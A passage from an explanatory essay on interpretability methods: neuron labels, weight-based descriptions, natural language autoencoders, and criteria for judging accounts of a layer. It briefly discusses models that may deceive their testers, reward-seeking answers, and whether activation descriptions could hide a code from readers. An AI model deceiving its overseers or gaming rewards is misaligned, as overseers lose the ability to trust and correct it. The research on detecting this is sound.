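Only the second label's extra words help with new texts. Coverage can't be the only measure, though, because the label "any word" would cover everything without helping to predict when the unit activates.

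Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing units, shows three labels for one neuron in the seventh layer of GPT-2 Small. One is "numbers and their related units", another is "Two digit numbers often as percents", and the longest describes words and numbers associated with percentages, especially in parentheses. None has a score. Testing the neuron on texts with "37 kilograms", "37%" and "(37%)" would help to choose between them. The first label would be best if the neuron were equally active on all three, and the longest would be best if it were active only on the percentages and more active inside parentheses.

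A one-sentence description of a polysemantic neuron may have to be either vague or very long. *NeuronScope* (2026) divides the activating texts into groups and writes a separate label for each. Each label can then be scored separately, so a good label can't hide a bad one.

### Descriptions from a neuron's weights

To describe the output side, an investigator can start from the weights with which an MLP neuron adds to the residual stream. The model turns the final state of the stream into one logit per token by multiplying it by a matrix $U$. Multiplying the neuron's output weights $w_{out}$ by the same matrix gives

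$$z = w_{out}\,U$$

which has one entry for each token in the vocabulary. Suppose the output weights are (1, −1), and the columns of $U$ are (2, 0) for "are" and (0, 2) for "is". The entries are then 2 and −2. An activation of 3 adds 6 to the logit of "are" and subtracts 6 from that of "is", while a negative activation does the opposite. So the positive and negative poles of the neuron need separate descriptions.

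This calculation requires no text, so it avoids the biases of a corpus. But it covers only the neuron's direct effect, leaving out the model's final rescaling and anything that later layers do with the result. It would miss an early-layer neuron that helped carry the subject's number forward without promoting any verb itself.

The list of promoted tokens can also mix several concepts. Avrahamy and colleagues noticed that neurons known to promote a single concept have a few extreme entries in $z$ and very small ones elsewhere. Their method, ROTATE, searches for a direction that has this pattern and is close to the neuron's weights. It then excludes the most extreme tokens and searches again, for 50 searches in all. They call each direction it finds a vocabulary channel.

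To test the channels on the output side, they inserted a neuron's output weights into a prompt designed to make the model put the vector into words. Removing one channel from the weights reduced the frequency of that channel's tokens by 87 to 90 percent, while removing a different channel of the same neuron slightly increased their frequency on average. This is good evidence that the channels separate parts of the weight vector, though less direct than measuring the effect on the model's predictions in ordinary text.

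Avrahamy and colleagues also applied ROTATE to the input weights and combined the channels into two descriptions of what activates each neuron, one for each pole. A judge model compared these with Transluce's labels for 150 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B. On moderately strong activations, ranked 100 to 500, the judge preferred the weight-based descriptions in 63 to 69 percent of comparisons. Transluce's labels come from the strongest activations, so it makes sense that they did worst here. However, the judge saw only texts that activated the neuron, so descriptions weren't penalized for also fitting texts that don't activate it. This gives an advantage to longer descriptions that mention more things.

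### Turning an activation into words and back

The methods so far give each unit one description for all texts. In May 2026, Anthropic researchers introduced a method that describes a whole activation vector at a single position. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, combine two modified copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives an activation vector $h$ from the residual stream in place of a word and writes a description $z$ of a few short paragraphs. The reconstructor is cut off after the layer that $h$ came from. It receives only the description and tries to rebuild the vector. Training reduces

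$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-\mathrm{AR}(z)\rVert^2$$

where $\mathrm{AR}(z)$ is the rebuilt vector. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, which rewards it for descriptions from which the reconstructor gets closer to $h$.

When both copies of the model started without any experience of the task, the verbalizer produced nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore had Claude Opus 4.5 guess, from the text alone, what a language model would be attending to at a given point, and trained both copies on these guesses first. They also added a KL penalty to keep the verbalizer's style close to this starting point. In some early runs without the initial training, the descriptions became garbled while the reconstruction improved.

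The measure of success is the fraction of variance explained:

$$\mathrm{FVE}=1-\frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-\bar h\rVert^2}$$

The score is 0 if the reconstructor does no better than always outputting the average activation $\bar h$, and 1 if it rebuilds every vector exactly. The score was 0.3 to 0.4 after the initial training and reached 0.6 to 0.8 in three Claude models.

The descriptions led to some useful discoveries. For example, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and the descriptions mentioned Russian well before the answer began. Anthropic then found training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in the original language.

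Editing a description can also change what the model does. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Opus 4.6 normally rhymes it with "rabbit", and the description of its activation at the line break already mentions a rabbit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced the rabbit with a mouse in the description, converted both versions back into vectors, and added the difference between them to the model's activation. When the change was large enough, "mouse" and "house" replaced "rabbit", though the edit worked only about half the time.

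In another test, the prompt asked for an odd number but indicated that even numbers would earn a reward. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made odd answers much more common. This is better evidence than the rhyme test, because the edit didn't contain the answer.

### Whether the words mean what they seem to mean

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue that rebuilding an activation from its description shows that the description contains enough information to identify the activation, but not that it describes the activation correctly. Suppose a verbalizer always writes "singular subject" when the subject is plural, and "plural subject" when it is singular. A reconstructor trained with it would learn the reversed code and rebuild the vectors perfectly.

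Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether the verbalizer's descriptions contained a code hidden in their exact wording. Paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their parts or translating them into French made the reconstruction only slightly worse, which is good evidence against a code that depends on particular words. The reversed code would pass the same test, though, because a French translation of "singular subject" would still be wrong in the same way.

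The edit test could catch it, because changing "singular" to "plural" in the description would in that case push the model towards "is", the opposite of what the words suggest. Šekrst and Geld accept that such edits show a causal connection but think they don't show what the state's content is. In the reward test, the edit may have worked much like a new instruction in the prompt, in which case it wouldn't show that the original state was a belief about rewards.

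You can check a description's claims about the text against the text itself. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* gives Anthropic's figures for Opus 4.6, in which 64 percent of claims about the general theme were right, compared with 28 percent of claims about particular people or things and 24 percent of claims about details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, even as reconstruction improved. Deleting a true claim from a description usually harmed reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to identify which claims were true.

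*How robust are natural language autoencoders* also gives clearer evidence that descriptions can score similarly on reconstruction but differ in accuracy. The experiment used two autoencoders trained on Qwen2.5-7B, one starting from ordinary guesses by Claude and the other from guesses that Claude had deliberately made false. They ended with almost the same FVE, 0.70 and 0.68, but 7.6 percent of the first autoencoder's claims were accurate about the text, compared with 0.7 percent of the second's.

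False descriptions may have rebuilt the vectors well partly because Claude usually quoted the last token correctly even when it made up the rest. Training on only the final paragraph, which covers that token, gave an FVE of 0.67. The false claims may also have stayed loosely related to the topic in a way the reconstructor could learn. Qwen2.5-7B is a small, older model, and its ordinary autoencoder was far less accurate than Anthropic's, so the percentages may not carry over to larger models. False descriptions can probably still reconstruct vectors well in those models because, as *Fixing rewards for NLA to reduce confabulation* points out, nothing in the reward penalizes a false claim.

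When every starting guess ended with the sentence "Carthage must be destroyed," reinforcement learning removed that sentence within 100 steps, because it took up space without helping to tell one activation from another. Training therefore removes text that never varies, but false text that does vary may remain.

A description can also omit something important and still have a high FVE. If whether the subject is singular or plural accounts for 0.5 percent of the variation in a layer, leaving it out of the description lowers FVE by at most 0.005. Elman's network was an earlier example of a component that mattered despite having little variation.

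The verbalizer is a language model, so it may add things it knows or infers. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites work in which models that describe activations often reported their own knowledge instead of the studied model's. The reconstructor can also mislead. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) warns that a large change in the rebuilt vector after someone reverses a claim doesn't show that the studied model is sensitive to that claim. If the edit also changes something else, the claim can seem several times better supported than it is.

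Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend reading the descriptions for recurring themes and testing the resulting hypotheses with other methods. If the description at "cabinet" in "The keys to the cabinet" mentions a plural subject, the investigator can collect descriptions for all four combinations of singular and plural subject and last noun, and count how often the claim matches the subject's number. The investigator can then use labelled sentences to find the direction that represents number, and change its value at "cabinet" from plural to singular. If the description changes to "singular subject" while the rest of the description stays the same, the claim depends on that direction. If the model also switches from "are" to "is", its choice of verb depends on that direction too.

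## Judging a readable account of a whole layer

A description of one unit can pass all of these tests and still explain very little about its layer. Understanding a layer requires a readable account of what its units respond to, how they combine and how they affect the output. The obvious starting point is a label for every neuron.

A layer of Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 MLP neurons. Each has a positive and a negative pole, so a full set of labels has 28,672 entries. If 3 percent of the poles have no explanation, about 860 are unexplained in the layer and about 27,500 in all 32 layers. The 3 percent is an assumption based on Cammarata's estimate of 2 to 4 percent for a different model, Qwen3-32B, which thezvi quotes in *I Can See Everything*.

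If the unexplained poles are scattered at random, a group of six, like the neurons for "an", has a 17 percent chance of including at least one. A circuit of 200 would include six on average, and almost certainly at least one. The labelled neurons would also add errors. Even if every label predicted its neuron's activation correctly on 99 percent of tokens, about 143 of the 14,336 predictions would still be wrong at a typical token.

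The labels also leave out combinations, the subject of Nanda's objection to Cammarata. The layer has about 411 million pairs of poles from different neurons. Most pairs probably don't matter, but even exact labels can miss one that does. In an earlier example, one neuron held the sentence type and another the product of sentence type and number. Their labels would be "active for questions" and "active for questions with plural subjects and statements with singular ones". Both labels are correct, but neither shows that the two neurons together determine the subject's number.

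### A processor with known workings

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tried the methods of neuroscience on a system that engineers already understand completely, the MOS 6502 processor. The chip has 3,510 transistors and was used in the Apple I, and a nearly identical chip ran Atari's game console. They simulated the 6502 as it started up the games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

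They first removed the transistors one at a time. Removing any one of 1,565 had no effect, and removing any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games. The remaining 385 affected only some of the games. The transistors carry out simple functions, such as parts of an addition, that aren't specific to any game, but an investigator might mistake some of them for "Donkey Kong transistors". The activity of some transistors varied strongly with the brightness of the last pixel drawn, although none of those examined was directly involved in setting it. Another method summarized the activity of all the transistors in six signals, some of which matched the chip's clock and its switch between reading and writing memory. These matches were real but revealed little about how the chip processes information.

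Every transistor in a chip has an exact description, because it is a switch with known connections. But a satisfying account of the chip starts with how an instruction arrives from memory, how a decoder turns it into signals, and how an arithmetic unit adds the numbers in two registers. It describes the adders, the logic gates and finally the transistors at lower levels, and it hardly mentions individual transistors.

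The comparison has limits. Engineers designed the chip in modules, and training may not produce anything as tidy. Starting a game also involves many operations at once, and Jonas and Kording think that removing transistors would have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single operation. Researchers use minimal pairs to try to isolate an operation in this way. Jonas and Kording also didn't try the equivalent of an interchange intervention, such as moving a register's contents from one run to another. That would probably have worked better, but it requires a hypothesis about what the register does.

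### Seven criteria

An account of a layer should meet seven criteria. The examples of failure concern number agreement.

| Criterion | Test | Example of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on new text | Predict activations on texts that nobody used to write the account | It works for "The keys to the cabinet" but not for "The keys that the guard lost" |
| Completeness | Remove everything the account omits and compare the outputs | It omits units that take over when the main ones are gone |
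| Truth to what the model uses | Change a value and check for the predicted effect | It includes a readable number unit with no outgoing weights |
| Brevity | Compare its length with the layer's weights | It lists the verb for every sentence beginning |
| Stability | Repeat the analysis with new texts and new random seeds | The second analysis finds different units |
| Superiority to rivals | Test cases where a rival account makes a different prediction | "The verb follows the last noun" fits the results equally well |
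| Usefulness to a reader | Have people predict the model's output with and without it | They do no better with it |

The strictest test of accuracy replaces all of the layer's activations with the ones the account predicts, then measures how much worse the model's output becomes. Leo Gao recommends a test like this in *an ambitious vision for interpretability*. Gao also recommends causal scrubbing to check whether the account describes what the model uses. This method swaps in activations from other texts wherever the account implies that the swap shouldn't matter. According to Gao, every existing technique scores exactly zero on the strongest measures researchers can think of, so researchers have to work with weaker ones.

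Completeness has a precise definition for circuits, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) discuss in *Evaluating Explanations*. Let $F(M)$ be the whole model's score on some behaviour and $F(C)$ the score when only the circuit $C$ is running. The circuit is complete if, for every set $K$ of its parts,

$$|F(C\setminus K)-F(M\setminus K)|$$

is small, so that the same damage has the same effect on the circuit as on the model. For example, an account of how GPT-2 Small produces the name "Mary" could be right about the three main attention heads and still be incomplete, because it leaves out the backup heads that make up for their loss.

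A circuit should also be minimal, which means that each part matters once some set of other parts is removed. This allows for redundancy. Neuron 11888, for example, belongs in an account of "an" even though removing it matters only when some of the other five neurons are gone too. Completeness and minimality can conflict, and some behaviours may have no circuit that reproduces them and fully satisfies both criteria.

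### How much the neuron communities cover

Shilov and colleagues searched Llama 3.1 8B for communities, or small groups of neurons, and measured how much of the model's behaviour these could account for. They counted a prompt as explained if one community passed their tests of necessity and sufficiency in at least one layer. By this standard, the communities explained 10.3 percent of held-out prompts. The figure fell to 8.7 percent when one community had to pass in at least four layers together, and to 3.3 percent for at least twelve.

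"Explained" here means only that a few neurons account for what certain layers contribute to one prediction, while attention and the other layers run as usual. A prompt counts as explained if the tests succeed in any of the 30 layers searched, so the share for a layer chosen in advance could be much lower than 10.3 percent.

Some groups pass by luck, so Shilov and colleagues made a baseline by shuffling neurons between communities within each layer, keeping the communities' sizes the same. In a smaller run, the shuffled groups explained about 3 percent of prompts in at least one layer, compared with 9.9 percent for the real communities. The 3.3 percent for twelve layers isn't comparable to this baseline, because a random group should be much less likely to pass in twelve layers than in one.

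To find out what the communities do, they had GPT-5.6 Terra classify those from one resolution setting that explained at least ten prompts.

| Function | Share of communities | Share of the prompts they explain |
|---|---|---|
| Common phrases | 42.3% | 31.3% |
| Suppressing a particular word | 19.5% | 19.6% |
| Formatting | 9.3% | 19.4% |
| Topic | 9.0% | 3.0% |
| Completing parts of words | 8.0% | 6.0% |
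| Retrieval and computation | 3.7% | 2.9% |
| Grammar | 2.9% | 15.3% |
| Other | 5.3% | 2.5% |

Grammar needs few communities because the same ones apply to many prompts. But all the communities at this setting together explained only 5.7 percent of prompts, so those for grammar explained less than 1 percent. Shilov and colleagues warn that the labels may be inaccurate or too broad.

They also stress that 10.3 percent is not an upper limit. The method examines only the last token of each prompt, and at each setting it assigns a neuron to only one community, although a neuron may take part in several mechanisms. The results also depend on the texts used in the search, and frequent behaviours are easier to find. So small groups of neurons may also explain many of the 90 percent of prompts left without an explanation.

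### Length

Each neuron in this layer has 12,288 weights, for a total of about 176 million. Ten-word labels for all the poles would come to about 287,000 words, the length of two or three novels. The labels would be far shorter than the weights, but a fair comparison also has to consider accuracy, since only the weights predict every activation exactly.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish three measures of an account's length: the number of things it mentions, its length in bits and the length of the shortest program that could generate it. Suppose a layer encodes ten independent yes-or-no properties. One dictionary has 20 entries, one for each answer, and ten are active at a time. Another has 1,024 entries, one for each combination of answers, and one is active at a time. The second gives a shorter account if we count active entries, but a longer one if we count bits. Specifying the layer's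 state takes 10 bits with either dictionary, but the second also needs 1,024 labels instead of 20. Ayonrinde and Jaburi report that using description length in sparse autoencoders avoids unwanted splitting of features and gives a principled way to choose the size of the dictionary.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi are most hopeful about compact proofs, which measure accuracy and brevity together. A program uses the network's weights and the proposed account to calculate a guaranteed minimum for the network's accuracy. A brute-force proof needs no account. It runs the network on every input, which takes 200 runs for 20 noun forms combined with ten phrases. If an account shows that the noun alone sets a stored number and that no phrase can alter it, checking the 20 nouns and ten phrases separately might be enough. A better account gives a stronger guarantee with less computation. But nobody yet knows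 how to get useful guarantees this way for much larger models.

### Stability

*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) separates two sources of instability in circuits, the sample of texts and the investigator's choice of settings and interventions. It measures the overlap between two circuits as the number of connections they share divided by the number that occur in either. Two circuits with 100 connections each, 80 of them shared, have an overlap of 80/120, or 0.67.

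Dictionary features can change greatly from one training run to another. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders with about 131,000 features on one MLP in Llama 3 8B. Runs that differed only in their random starting weights shared just 30 percent of their features. They conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activations, not a list of the features the model actually uses.

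Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) offer a less pessimistic reading in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They found that the stable features carry most of the information needed to reconstruct activations and preserve predictions, while each unstable feature has little effect. Groups of unstable features can also span the same small space in every run, even when their individual directions differ. In the worked example, one run might produce features for number and animacy, and another might produce $h_1$ and $h_2$. Each feature is 45 degrees from the nearest one in the other run, so none has a close match, but both pairs span the same plane. An investigator should therefore compare groups of features as well as single ones.

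Some methods are much more stable. The circuits in *Certified Circuits* (2026) had an average overlap of 0.97 across 40 runs for each of 100 image classes. These runs differed only in the method's random choices. The high overlap doesn't show that the circuits are correct, because a method could make the same mistake every time.

### Rival accounts that pass the same tests

More than one account can meet these standards. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks so small that they could check nearly every possible explanation. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

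They first looked for parts of the network that compute XOR perfectly on their own, and found 85. They then tried to interpret each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0 when both inputs are 0, 0.5 when only one input is 1, and 1 when both are. The neuron computes OR if 0.5 counts as "on" and AND if it counts as "off". Either reading is valid if the later neurons also have readings that fit it. The 85 circuits had an average of 536 valid readings each, or about 45,500 in total.

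Starting from a proposed procedure still left more than one explanation. Méloux and colleagues took two different procedures for computing XOR and searched for neurons that matched their steps under interchange interventions. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each procedure. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and none of the networks had exactly one. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four tasks.

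This is strong evidence that the usual tests don't guarantee a unique explanation. It is weaker evidence about language models, because two binary inputs give only four cases (apart from a little added noise), so rival explanations have few chances to make different predictions. Sentences provide far more chances. For example, a sentence whose subject and last noun don't match can separate "follows the subject" from "follows the last noun". Méloux and colleagues accept that large models may differ but think someone would have to show why the problem should disappear. They also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones.

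### Explanatory virtues

Ayonrinde and Jaburi start from a similar problem in published research, where two groups proposed contradictory mechanisms for how the same model performs a task. They respond with a list of explanatory virtues, properties drawn from four traditions in the philosophy of science that they think make an explanation more likely to be true. Before comparing explanations, they require each one to concern the model itself, refer to real parts of it, trace the causes step by step and make testable predictions.

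The Bayesian tradition values explanations that make the observations probable. Ayonrinde and Jaburi separate how well an explanation $E$ accounts for each observation $x_i$ from how well it connects them, which they call co-explanation:

$$\mathrm{CoEx}(E)=\log\frac{P(x_1,\dots,x_n\mid E)}{\prod_i P(x_i\mid E)}$$

Suppose a damaged network gets the verbs after both "the keys" and "the dogs" wrong. On one account, both verbs depend on a single stored value, which the damage had a 50 percent chance of hitting. On the other, each verb has its own memorized entry, and the damage had a separate 50 percent chance of hitting each. Each error has a probability of ½ on both accounts, but the probability of both errors occurring together is ½ on the first and ¼ on the second. The first account therefore has 1 bit of co-explanation, because it makes the two errors twice as likely to occur together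 as they would be if they were independent. The second has none.

From Thomas Kuhn come consistency, simplicity and fruitfulness, which is success on data that weren't available when someone wrote the explanation. From the physicist David Deutsch comes the idea that a good explanation is hard to vary. Formally, no small edit should increase

$$\log P(\text{data}\mid E)-k(E)$$

where $k$ is the explanation's complexity. Suppose the description "active after plural subjects" fails on five sentences, at a cost of 5 bits each. Listing one of them as an exception gains 5 bits but might take 20 bits to write, so the edit makes the description worse. If all five have a long phrase before the verb, adding "except after long phrases" might also take 20 bits but would gain 25. The original description was then too easy to improve. The fourth tradition, which goes back to Carl Hempel, values general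 laws.

By these standards, sparse autoencoders tend to be ad hoc, because researchers can always enlarge the dictionary or allow more active features. Most circuit studies explain one task at a time and rarely show how circuits for related tasks share parts. These criticisms are useful, but the framework doesn't specify how much accuracy to give up for simplicity. It also assumes that simpler explanations are more likely to be true. That may not hold for a trained network, because training rewards good predictions whether or not the mechanism is simple. In Méloux and colleagues' experiments, simplicity was not enough to single out one explanation.

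### Can a person predict the model better?

An account can do well on technical measures and still not help anyone who reads it. Researchers call an account's usefulness to readers "simulatability." *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) measures it as a person's accuracy in predicting the model's outputs with the explanations, minus their accuracy without them.

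The choice of sentences strongly affects how much the test can show about the account. If a model chooses the right verb in 90 of 100 sentences, a person who knows English can predict 90 of its choices without the account by always giving the right verb, so the account can add at most 10 correct predictions. A better test would use sentences on which the model often fails, or have people predict what the model will do after an intervention.

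Studies with people are slow, so researchers often have a language model simulate the reader. But *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that the simulator can bypass the explanation, for example by working out the answer from the text alone. An investigator could check for this by giving the simulator an account of a different layer, which shouldn't help it. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) tests people and language models before and after they see a model's explanations of its own behaviour. The same design would work for an account of a layer.

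### Complete or partial

Gao thinks researchers should still aim for full understanding. Two hypotheses about a model can predict the same behaviour in every available test, for example when the model may be deceiving its testers. Looking inside the model then makes them much easier to tell apart. Gao also expects that knowing why a method works will help researchers judge whether it will work on future models. As evidence of progress, Gao points to a 2022 circuit that had more than two dozen attention heads, and to newer circuits that explain similarly complex behaviours with about half a dozen small parts. The newer circuits come from models that Gao's group trained to be easier to interpret.

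Cammarata goes further and argues that understanding the whole network may be easier than understanding only the interesting parts. Each explained neuron limits what the neurons connected to it could be doing, just as each answer in a crossword limits the answers that cross it.

One reply to Gao's post calls full understanding unattainable, because a model contains more detail than a person can hold in mind. Answering one question at a time doesn't avoid this problem, since a perfect answer requires showing that nothing elsewhere in the model invalidates it. Google DeepMind's interpretability team has also moved away from complete reverse-engineering. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, it recommends working directly on important problems and measuring progress on proxy tasks, which are testable stand-ins for those problems. With this approach, incompatible explanations matter less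 if they all predict the behaviour in question or help to control it.

How much of a layer needs explaining seems to depend on the claim. A partial account, such as the circuit of about 200 neurons that Arora and colleagues found, can be enough to show that Llama's verbs agree with the subject in sentences like "The keys to the cabinet", if the investigator reports how often it fails on new sentences. The 860 unexplained poles matter only if they affect the verb, which ablation can test. It is much harder to show that nothing in the layer would make the model choose the wrong verb in some rare context. That claim covers every pole and every combination of poles, and a partial account leaves many of them unexamined.
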